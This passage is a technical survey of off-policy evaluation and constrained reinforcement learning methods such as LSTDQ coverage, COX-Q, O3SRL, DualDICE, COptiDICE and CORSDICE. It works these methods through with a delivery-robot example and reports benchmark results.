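Foster and colleagues note that adding a single function to a class can destroy completeness, even though a larger class is usually safer because it is more likely to contain the true value function. An engineer who replaces a small network with a larger one therefore can't be sure that completeness still holds, and there is no simple way to test it from the log.

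### One coverage condition for linear methods

Researchers had proposed several measures of coverage for linear evaluation, each with its own assumptions. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive one that includes the main earlier ones as special cases. They study LSTDQ, an older algorithm that skips the rounds of regression and solves directly for the weights at which another round would change nothing. For the feature vector φ, with φ′ the features of the next state and an action drawn from π′, it solves Aθ = v, where

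A = E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ] and v = E[φc]

A common measure of coverage was how close A is to having no inverse. But this number changes if someone multiplies all the features by ten, and it ignores where the episodes start. Amortila and colleagues replace it with

C_φ = (1 − γ)² φ_0ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ_0

where φ_0 is the average feature vector at the start under π′, and Σ = E[φφᵀ]. The main part of the error is then proportional to

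(V_max/(1 − γ)) · √(C_φ log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of logged steps and V_max is the largest possible return.

C_φ measures how well the data cover a discounted average of predicted features. The predictions start from φ_0 and repeatedly apply the best linear rule for predicting the next features from the current ones. The predicted features can differ from those the policy would really produce, and they can even grow without limit.

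In the example with states A and B, the data are half A and half B, and the process starts in A. With a table and γ = 0.83, C_φ is the average squared importance ratio of the states. It equals 1.4, so the data cover the process well. With the single feature, C_φ is about 720. The rule then predicts that the feature grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, which nearly cancels the discounting. At γ = 5/6 the two cancel exactly, so the matrix A has no inverse and the data cannot determine w.

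When the features are complete, the linear rule predicts the average next features exactly, and C_φ equals the standard measure of coverage for complete classes. When the features only sort states into groups, C_φ equals a measure that earlier work had derived for grouped states. C_φ also equals the average squared weight in a method that reweights states and actions directly, so the two approaches need the same coverage if both are linear. The analysis still assumes that the true value function is linear in the features.

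### An upper bound on the cost

An estimate just below the limit is weak evidence that a policy is feasible, so a cautious agent adds a margin before it compares the estimate with the limit:

Ĵ_C(π′) + z · (standard error) ≤ b

For a single policy chosen beforehand, z = 1.64 gives about a 5% risk of accepting a policy that breaks the limit, if the errors are roughly normal. The risk is higher when an optimiser compares many policies on the same data. Jiang and Li's agent, for example, chose among 40 candidates at a time.

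Suppose that 40 policies all have a true cost return of 0.12, the limit is 0.1, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02. On average, the lowest estimate is 0.077, well within the limit. The table shows the probability that at least one policy's estimate is within the limit.

| Margin | Highest estimate that passes | Chance that at least one policy passes |
|---|---|---|
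| None | 0.100 | 99.9% |
| 1.64 standard errors | 0.067 | 15% |
| 3.02 standard errors | 0.040 | 0.1% |

The last margin keeps the total risk below 5% for any 40 infeasible policies, including those only slightly over the limit. It would also reject most policies with a true cost of 0.05, so the engineers give up some return. They can use the smaller margin if they choose one policy using part of the log and test it on the rest.

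None of these margins protects against bias. The engineers whose function ignored the robot's speed estimated a cost of 0.05, but the true cost is 0.25. With 9,900 episodes, the standard error is about 0.005, so the estimate passes even with the largest margin. A valid upper bound therefore requires an unbiased estimator, such as the doubly robust one, or a reliable limit on the bias.

### Learning from replayed data

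Deep reinforcement learning algorithms keep changing the policy throughout training. Off-policy agents store past steps in a replay buffer and use them to train a network, the critic, to predict costs. They then adjust the policy towards actions with a high predicted return minus λ times the predicted cost. If the critic underestimates an action's cost, the policy moves towards that action. The critic's next training targets depend on the new policy, so the error also spreads to earlier states.

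*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method designed to counter the underestimation of costs. Several critics each predict the whole distribution of the total cost as a list of quantiles. COX-Q pools and sorts these quantiles, then drops the lowest ones, which raises the cost estimate. For rewards, it drops the highest ones.

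COX-Q also limits the costs incurred during exploration. While collecting data, the agent shifts its actions in the direction that promises more return. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, it changes the direction so that the predicted cost doesn't rise and the predicted return doesn't fall. It also shortens the step if the average cost prediction would otherwise exceed the limit, and explores less when recent costs have been too high. All of this depends on the critics, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q does not control costs early in training, when the critics are still inaccurate.

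The COX-Q experiments covered four walking robots with a speed limit, five navigation tasks and three driving scenarios. The walking and navigation experiments used ten random seeds. On the walking robots, with a cost limit of 5 per episode, COX-Q learned from less data than the on-policy methods and kept the cost during data collection near or below the limit.

In navigation, where costs are rarer, all the critics underestimated costs early on, and the agents exceeded the limit of 10. Dropping the lowest quantiles could also slow learning too much, so Li and colleagues replaced this step with an estimate based on the highest-cost outcomes. The exploration rule made little difference here. They conclude that when costs are rare, the main obstacle is underestimating them rather than exploration.

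In the driving scenarios, a collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation had a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01. Each method had one training run of 512,000 steps, followed by 2,000 test drives. CPPOPID is an on-policy Lagrangian method. CAL is an off-policy method with cautious cost estimates, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost incurred while collecting data. ORAC used the same type of critics as COX-Q in this test.

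| Scenario and measure | CPPOPID | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: violations in tests | 430 | 193 | 100 | 103 |
| Overtaking: drives that ran out of time | 0 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Overtaking: unsafe events in training | 3,697 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection: violations in tests | 214 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| Intersection: drives that ran out of time | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Intersection: unsafe events in training | 4,969 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
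| T-junction: violations in tests | 289 | 36 | 33 | 21 |
| T-junction: drives that ran out of time | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| T-junction: unsafe events in training | 5,513 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q has the best overall test results, though CAL had fewer unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. Each method was run only once, so small differences may be due to chance. No method came close to meeting the limit. With each violation counted as a cost of 10, COX-Q's average undiscounted cost per drive was 0.07 at the intersection, about 0.1 at the T-junction and 0.5 when overtaking. Li and colleagues set the limit near zero so that the agent would keep learning to reduce its cost.

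### Learning a constrained policy from a fixed log

An agent that learns offline has only the logged data, so it cannot correct its mistakes with new data as an agent with a replay buffer can. For this setting, Le, Voloshin and Yue proposed a method in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) that alternates between learning a policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and updating the multiplier. It uses fitted Q evaluation to estimate the policy's cost. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues object that the method has to evaluate policies several times in every iteration, which takes a lot of computation and lets estimation errors carry over from one iteration to the next.

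Their own method, O3SRL, begins from the same alternation. For a multiplier λ, it replaces each logged reward r with

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)b)

and passes the log to any offline learning algorithm for ordinary MDPs. Relabelling needs no new data, and most measures of coverage depend little or not at all on the reward, so the same log can serve for every λ. A no-regret algorithm then chooses the next λ. "No-regret" means that, over many rounds, its choices do on average as well as the best fixed λ. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average policy and multiplier come within

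ε_offline(n) + R_T/T

of a solution to the Lagrangian problem. R_T is the total regret after T rounds, so the second term vanishes with more computation. The first term is the error of the offline learner with n samples, and only more or better data can reduce it.

This general version still needs a cost estimate to update λ. In the practical version, λ can take only K fixed values, and a bandit algorithm learns which is best from noisy results of the values it has tried. The bandit algorithm needs only one rough value per round, which the offline learner already supplies for the penalised reward. The learner also takes only a few gradient steps each round instead of training a policy from scratch.

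Two values of λ can be enough, because the policy changes slowly and in effect trains on their average over time. If the robot's engineers allow only 0 and 3, choosing 3 two thirds of the time gives the correct average of 2.

O3SRL thus avoids a separate evaluation step, but it still depends on learned values. The proof for the practical version assumes that the offline learner's value estimate is right on average. A learner that optimises its policy against that estimate will tend to violate this assumption, for the same reason that the best of 40 estimates is too optimistic.

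Chemingui and colleagues tested the method on DSRL, a 2024 benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning. Its fixed data sets give a reward and a cost for each step, and a method has to use them to learn a policy that meets a given cost limit. They report that O3SRL kept within strict limits while earning high rewards. With two values of λ, it matched or exceeded the best earlier methods, and using more than five brought little further improvement. One of the earlier methods, FISOR, also produced safe policies under tight limits but earned much less reward, because it minimises the cost instead of using all that the limit allows.

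Benchmarks like DSRL evaluate a learned policy by running it in a simulator. This is a fair way to compare learning methods, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have known from the log alone that the policy was safe. The robot's engineers have no simulator, so if they trained a policy with O3SRL, they would still need an upper bound on its cost, estimated from episodes not used in training.

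## Reweighting states instead of trajectories

The engineers can also estimate the bolder policy's cost directly from the logged costs by weighting each one by the product of its step's state-distribution ratio and action ratio. In long episodes these weights can be far smaller than trajectory weights, but they require the engineers to learn the state-distribution ratio from the log.

### Opposite policies on a ring

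Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with states arranged in a ring. At each step the agent moves one state clockwise or anticlockwise, and each clockwise move earns a reward of 1. Suppose the old policy moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the new one with probability 0.4. The new policy's average reward per step is then 0.4.

The trajectory weight contains a factor of 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 for every clockwise move and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for every anticlockwise move. The average squared factor under the old policy is 7/6, so after 100 steps the variance of the weight is about (7/6)^100, or 5 million.

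Yet in the long run both policies spend the same share of their time in every state. Under the old policy, the agent enters each state on 60% of its visits to one neighbour and 40% of its visits to the other. The new policy swaps these percentages, which makes no difference when all states are equally common. (The number of states is odd, so the agent can't keep alternating between two halves of the ring.) The state-distribution ratio is therefore 1 everywhere, and the weight of each step is the ratio for its action, 0.67 or 1.5.

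With these weights, an estimate of the average reward from one 100-step trajectory has a standard error of 0.033. Ordinary trajectory weights would need about 250 million such trajectories to match that accuracy.

### Averaging over histories

This change does not help on the delivery robot's original route, where a fast run still has a weight of 5 × 5 = 25. A state's weight is the average of the trajectory weights of all histories that lead to it, and only one history leads to the shortcut.

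The roadworks that divert half of all main-road deliveries add a second history. Out of 1,000 logged deliveries, 100 turn into the shortcut and arrive with a trajectory weight of 5. Another 450 choose the main road, which has a weight of 0.56, and arrive by diversion. The average over all 550 arrivals is

(100 × 5 + 450 × 0.56)/550 ≈ 1.36

which is again the state-distribution ratio. It makes no difference to the cost of a fast run how the robot got onto the shortcut, so giving every arrival the same weight removes noise. The variance of the cost estimate falls from 6.5 to 2.4 per delivery. For a standard error of 0.025, the engineers need about 3,900 deliveries instead of 10,300.

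### Learning the ratio from the flow equation

To calculate 1.36, the engineers only had to count arrivals in the log and know both policies' action probabilities. They did not need to know how often the roadworks divert the robot. The same calculation works for any MDP, because the new policy's state distribution must satisfy the flow equation. Write w(s) for the state-distribution ratio and ρ(a | s) for the action ratio. Replacing d^π′(s) by w(s)d^π(s) in the flow equation gives

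w(s′) d^π(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d^π(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) · w(s) ρ(a | s)

In a large state space the engineers can't check this equation one state at a time, since most states appear in the log only once. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply both sides by a test function f(s′) and add up over all states. The difference between the two sides is

L(w, f) = (1 − γ) E_μ[f(s_0)] + γ E_π[w(s) ρ(a | s) f(s′)] − E_π[w(s) f(s)]

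where E_π is an average over logged steps, with later steps discounted. Every term is now an average that the engineers can compute without a model of the environment. If the old policy visits every state, w is the correct ratio exactly when L(w, f) = 0 for every f. A test function that is 1 on the shortcut and 0 elsewhere gives the robot's arrival count again.

Nobody can try every function, so the method searches for the worst one in some class F and adjusts w to reduce the violation:

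min_w max_{f∈F} L(w, f)²

Both w and f can be neural networks that train against each other. Liu and colleagues also give a version that needs no training for f. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two states are. Without discounting, the maximum is then the average of

Δ · Δ̄ · k(s′, s̄′), where Δ = w(s)ρ(a | s) − w(s′)

over pairs of logged steps, with a bar marking the second step of each pair. In this undiscounted version w = 0 would also satisfy every test, so the method rescales w to have an average of 1.

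### Which test functions matter

For estimating a cost, the most important test function is the new policy's own cost value function. By the Bellman equation, V_C^π′(s) is the average of c + γV_C^π′(s′) over the new policy's actions. Put this into the last term of L, and the terms with V_C^π′(s′) cancel:

L(w, V_C^π′) = (1 − γ) J_C(π′) − E_π[w(s) ρ(a | s) c(s, a)]

The right-hand side is the true cost return minus the estimate, both multiplied by 1 − γ. If F contains this value function, this error is therefore no larger than the worst remaining violation, apart from sampling noise. Otherwise, the weights can pass every test and still give the wrong cost.

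Suppose the only test function for the robot without roadworks is 1 while a delivery is under way and 0 once it has finished. A weight of 1.67 at both the junction and the shortcut passes this test. The estimated cost is 0.01 × 1.67 × 5 = 0.083, which is within the limit of 0.1, although the true cost is 0.25. If the engineers add the true value function, which is 0.25 at the junction and 0.5 on the shortcut, as a test function, they find a violation of 0.167, the difference between the true and estimated costs. But they don't know this function in advance, and if they did, they would not need the weights. In practice they choose a broad class of test functions and hope that it contains one close to the true value function.

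Liu and colleagues tested the method on a taxi in a grid with 2,000 states, a pendulum that the agent must hold upright, and simulated traffic lights. In the taxi task, the method's estimates were almost as good as those from running the new policy. The discounted taxi experiments used 200 trajectories of 400 steps by default. Longer trajectories made the method more accurate but made importance sampling worse. The new policy came from 1,000 rounds of training, and the old policy was a mixture of it and an earlier version from 950 rounds, so the two policies were probably not very different.

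### Logs from unknown policies

The action ratio ρ(a | s) requires the probability that the old policy gave to each logged action. The engineers don't have these probabilities if human drivers made some of the deliveries, or if the log combines several versions of the software. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, avoid the problem by learning one ratio for the whole state-action pair:

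ζ(s, a) = d^π′(s, a)/d^D(s, a)

Here d^D(s, a) is the share of logged steps with that state and action. The flow equation for pairs says that, for every test function ν(s, a),

E_D[ζ(s, a)(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′))] = (1 − γ) E[ν(s_0, a_0)]

E_D averages over logged steps, while a′ and a_0 are sampled from the new policy. The old policy's probabilities do not appear anywhere.

DualDICE finds ζ by minimizing a quadratic. The expression ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m, so if m is the frequency of a pair in the log and n is its frequency under the new policy, the best x is the ratio. Estimating the term with n would require data from the new policy, so Nachum and colleagues replace x(s, a) with ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)]. In the expected discounted sum along a trajectory of the new policy, all terms cancel except ν(s_0, a_0), as in the proof of the performance difference identity. The term with n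 can then be estimated from starting states alone.

One difficulty remains. The expression to minimise contains the square of an average over next states, and the log usually has just one next state for each pair. The square of a single sample is too large on average when the environment is random. The identity ½x² = max_ζ (xζ − ½ζ²) removes the square and gives the final problem:

min_ν max_ζ E_D[(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′))ζ(s, a) − ½ζ(s, a)²] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s_0, a_0)]

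At the solution, ζ is the ratio they want.

On the robot's original route, this learned ratio gives a better estimate than the exact one. Suppose 100 deliveries include two fast runs instead of the expected one. With the exact weight of 25, the estimated cost is 0.5. If ζ is a table, DualDICE fits the weights to the log and gives each fast run a weight of 12.5, so the estimate is 0.25. This estimate is correct for any log with at least one fast run, as is the estimate from a table of learned values.

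If the log has no fast run, the ratio has a zero denominator. If ν is stored in a table, the engineers would notice this, because raising ν for fast driving lowers the objective without limit and the problem has no solution. A neural network generalizes from other steps and may hide the gap. Nachum and colleagues therefore assume that the log covers everything the new policy does and that the ratios are bounded.

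Under this assumption and some milder ones, they bound the mean squared error by a sum of three terms. The first depends on how well the chosen functions can represent ν and ζ. The second is the error left by imperfect training, and the third shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of logged steps. Larger networks reduce the first term but make the second hard to control. With linear functions, the training error falls at a known rate, but the functions may represent ν and ζ poorly.

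The experiments compared DualDICE with a method based, like that of Liu and colleagues, on the flow equation with action ratios. The two were about equally accurate on the taxi task when both could solve it exactly with matrix operations. With neural networks, DualDICE gave stable estimates on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on Reacher, where it controls a simulated arm. The other method did badly on Cartpole unless the policies were similar, and on Reacher it was too unstable to learn anything. DualDICE still trains two functions against each other, and its accuracy depended heavily on the shape of the penalty. Replacing the square with the power 1.5 worked best.

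### How the error grows with the horizon

The ring suggests that state weights remove the exponential growth in variance, and *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* gives conditions under which they do. Suppose rewards or costs lie between 0 and 1, the episode has T steps, and the process settles into a stable long-run distribution. If the state and action ratios are bounded and the state distributions vary smoothly, the variance with exact weights grows at most as T². The standard deviation then grows at most in proportion to T. Since the total reward or cost can also be as large as T, the error does not grow relative to that maximum.

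Under similar assumptions, the variance of trajectory weights grows exponentially with the horizon. So does the variance of per-decision weights, unless discounting or shrinking rewards offset the growing products of action ratios. Discounting is enough if γ times the largest action ratio is at most 1. At γ = 0.99, this means no action can be more than about 1% more likely under the new policy than under the old one.

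The T² rate can't be improved in general. Suppose the first action sends the agent into one of two long corridors, and every step in the first corridor earns a reward of 1. The old policy chooses between the corridors with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the first. Each step there has a weight of 2, so the weighted total is either 0 or 2T, and its variance is T². As on the robot's route, each state has only one history, so there are no different histories to average over.

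State weights can be worse than trajectory weights in short episodes. In one two-step example, the variance is 0.23 with trajectory weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with exact state weights. Weighting steps separately can break up rewards that would otherwise offset each other, as with the robot's deposit and refund. The paper also cites 2019 experiments by Voloshin and colleagues in which state weights sometimes gave less accurate estimates than the older methods.

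Errors in the learned weights add to the error of the estimate. If the weights have mean squared error ε_w, the mean squared error of the estimate is of order T²(1 + ε_w). This bound is reassuring only if ε_w is small, and the engineers can't check that without data from the new policy.

### Choosing the policy and the price together

So far, the new policy has been given. An offline learner has to find it, and each change to the policy requires new weights. *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon et al., 2021) instead solves for the weights directly in problems without cost limits. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru et al., 2022) adds those limits.

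COptiDICE starts from the linear program over visits and adds a penalty for moving away from the log:

maximise Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r(s, a) − α Σ_{s,a} d^D(s, a) h(x(s, a)/d^D(s, a))

subject to the flow equation, x(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)b. The function h is strictly convex with h(1) = 0, and α sets how cautious the learner is. At α = 0 this is the ordinary linear program.

The cost limit has the usual Lagrange multiplier λ, and the flow equation has a multiplier ν(s) for each state. For fixed multipliers, the best weight w(s, a) = x(s, a)/d^D(s, a) depends only on

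e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

which is the advantage of the action under the penalised reward if ν is read as a value function. With h(w) = ½(w − 1)², for example,

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/α)

COptiDICE keeps a state-action pair's logged frequency if its advantage is zero and raises it if the advantage is positive. It drops any pair whose advantage is −α or lower.

Substituting these weights into the Lagrangian leaves a convex minimisation over ν and λ. Its gradient in λ is the limit minus the weighted cost, (1 − γ)b − E_D[w(s, a)c(s, a)], so λ rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. The weights that define the policy therefore also estimate its cost, without the separate evaluation step that earlier offline methods needed. Most constrained methods train a policy, a critic and a multiplier with three different objectives, which Lee and colleagues consider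 very unstable in practice.

For the robot, the table shows the solution for three values of α, with exact frequencies from the cautious policy (p = q = 0.1) and a limit of 0.1.

| α | p | q | J | J_C | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.55 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 2 |

At α = 0.01, the method finds the best feasible policy. The Lagrange multiplier is 2, where slow and fast driving have the same penalised reward. The penalty for departing from the logged data breaks this tie, so the policy doesn't switch back and forth. But each logged run on the shortcut now counts ten times, and a log of 100 deliveries contains only about ten such runs. A larger α reduces the reliance on these runs but also lowers the reward.

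### A pessimistic cost estimate

When Lee and colleagues limited the estimated cost itself, the resulting policies could greatly exceed the limit in the real environment. Errors in the estimated cost matter more than errors in the estimated return, because meeting a limit depends on the cost's actual value, while improving the return mainly depends on identifying which actions are better.

COptiDICE therefore limits an upper bound on the cost. It looks for the reweighting of the logged samples that makes the estimated cost as high as possible. The reweighted data must still satisfy the flow equation, and their KL divergence from the log can be at most ε. For each cost, this reduces to a minimisation over a number τ ≥ 0 and a function χ(s):

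τ log E_D[exp((w(s, a)(c(s, a) + γχ(s′) − χ(s)) + (1 − γ)χ(s_0))/τ)] + τε

With ε = 0, the bound equals the plain estimate, and a larger ε raises it. CoinDICE, an earlier method, uses a similar bound to evaluate a fixed policy, and setting ε = 3.84/N there gives a valid 95% upper bound as the number of samples N grows. COptiDICE leaves ε as a setting to tune and computes the bound as if the weights were correct, so errors in the weights can still make the bound too low.

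The bound can only shift weight between logged samples. If none of the robot's 100 deliveries had a cost, which happens 37% of the time, the upper bound is zero for every ε. The engineers would need to add their own cost for unseen actions.

### Weights that correct only the actions

OptiDICE and COptiDICE performed worse than other offline methods on large problems with continuous states and actions. Later variants update ν with a semi-gradient, a technique from deep reinforcement learning that treats the value of the next state as a constant. They also replace the starting states with states from the log. Training became more stable, and the policies earned more reward.

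Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this changes what the weights mean. They studied a simple version, SemiDICE, which fits Q(s, a) to r + γν(s′) by regression and then minimises

E_D[ν(s) + αh*((Q(s, a) − ν(s))/α)], where h*(y) = max_{x≥0} (xy − h(x))

The slope of h* is the weight w(s, a). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each ν(s) is zero, so

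Σ_a π_D(a | s) w(s, a) = 1 in every state s

where π_D(a | s) is the share of each action in the logged visits to s. The weights are therefore ratios of action probabilities, which Kim and colleagues call a policy correction. They change what the agent does in each state but leave the states as frequent as they were in the log. In the original method, ν was the multiplier that enforced the flow equation, and the semi-gradient removes this role.

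Suppose the robot's learner arrives at the bolder policy, p = q = 0.5. Its weights are 5 for turning into the shortcut and 5 for driving fast. In 100 logged deliveries, the weighted number of turns into the shortcut is 50, but the weighted number of visits to the shortcut is only 10. The estimated cost is therefore 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 instead of 0.25. This is below the limit, so the learner lowers the penalty on cost when it should raise it. When Kim and colleagues added a cost limit to SemiDICE in this way, the resulting algorithm completely failed to meet the limit.

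The policies themselves can still be good, because a learner that copies the weighted actions only needs the relative weights within each state. SemiDICE also avoids a problem with the original method, which can give every logged action in a state a weight of zero if the new policy would never visit that state. The learner then has no actions to copy there, even though a real agent may reach the state by accident. In SemiDICE the weights average 1 in every state, so they can't all be zero.

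Kim and colleagues confirmed the difference in 300 runs on random finite MDPs. OptiDICE's weights satisfied the flow equation, but SemiDICE's did not. Among other semi-gradient methods, f-DVL returns a constant multiple of a policy correction, and ODICE returns something between the two kinds of weight. Xu and colleagues had independently found a similar formulation for learning without constraints.

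### Restoring the state weights

CORSDICE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, keeps SemiDICE's action weights w(a | s) and calculates the missing state weights w(s) from the flow equation:

w(s′) d^D(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} w(s) w(a | s) d^D(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

The action weights are now fixed, so these equations determine w(s) completely. Kim and colleagues still add a convex penalty on w(s), which can't change the solution but turns the search for it into one convex minimisation over a multiplier for each state, instead of a minimax problem with two networks. The minimisation applies a convex function to an average over actions and next states, so estimating that average from a single sample would again bias the result. An extra network therefore learns the average by regression.

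Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the action weights with SemiDICE, using the reward r − λc.
2. Calculate the state weights for the resulting policy.
3. Estimate the cost as E_D[w(s) w(a | s) c(s, a)] and update λ.

For the robot, the second step gives the shortcut a weight of 5, and the estimated cost of the bolder policy is 0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25.

To test the estimates, Kim and colleagues trained SemiDICE policies on logs from three simulated robots and compared the estimated discounted returns with the actual ones. The table shows the root mean squared error.

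| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE's action weights alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With CORSDICE's state weights | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The state weights cut the error by at least two thirds on every robot. The comparison is slightly unusual for DualDICE, which takes a finished policy as input, because here someone first has to extract one from the weights. The test also measured returns, which walking robots earn at almost every step, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be for a rare cost like the robot's.

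Kim and colleagues trained each method on 38 tasks from the DSRL benchmark with five seeds and ran the policies in the simulator. The table gives average returns and costs, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. The first method imitates only the safe logged trajectories.

| Tasks | Imitating safe trajectories | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21) | 0.35 at cost 0.68 | 0.48 at cost 1.78 | 0.40 at cost 0.71 |
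| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.49 at cost 0.84 | 0.59 at cost 1.47 | 0.54 at cost 0.77 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.45 at cost 0.18 | 0.73 at cost 1.58 | 0.62 at cost 0.85 |

CORSDICE's average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on 25, despite its pessimistic estimate, and imitation exceeded it on 8. Exceeding the limit explains only part of COptiDICE's higher return. On Swimmer, both methods met the limit, and COptiDICE's return was 0.56, compared with 0.09 for CORSDICE. On one of the car tasks, CORSDICE met the limit with a return slightly below zero. These results come from CORSDICE's developers, who also ran COptiDICE for the comparison and acknowledge that performance can depend on the choice of penalty.

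They also combined the method with a diffusion model, a more flexible kind of policy network, and tested it on 26 tasks with tighter limits. Only this version and FISOR, the cost-minimising method, met the limit on every task. The two had nearly equal returns on Safety Gymnasium, at 0.29 and 0.30. The CORSDICE version had higher returns on Bullet Safety Gym (0.47 against 0.39) and MetaDrive (0.43 against 0.36).
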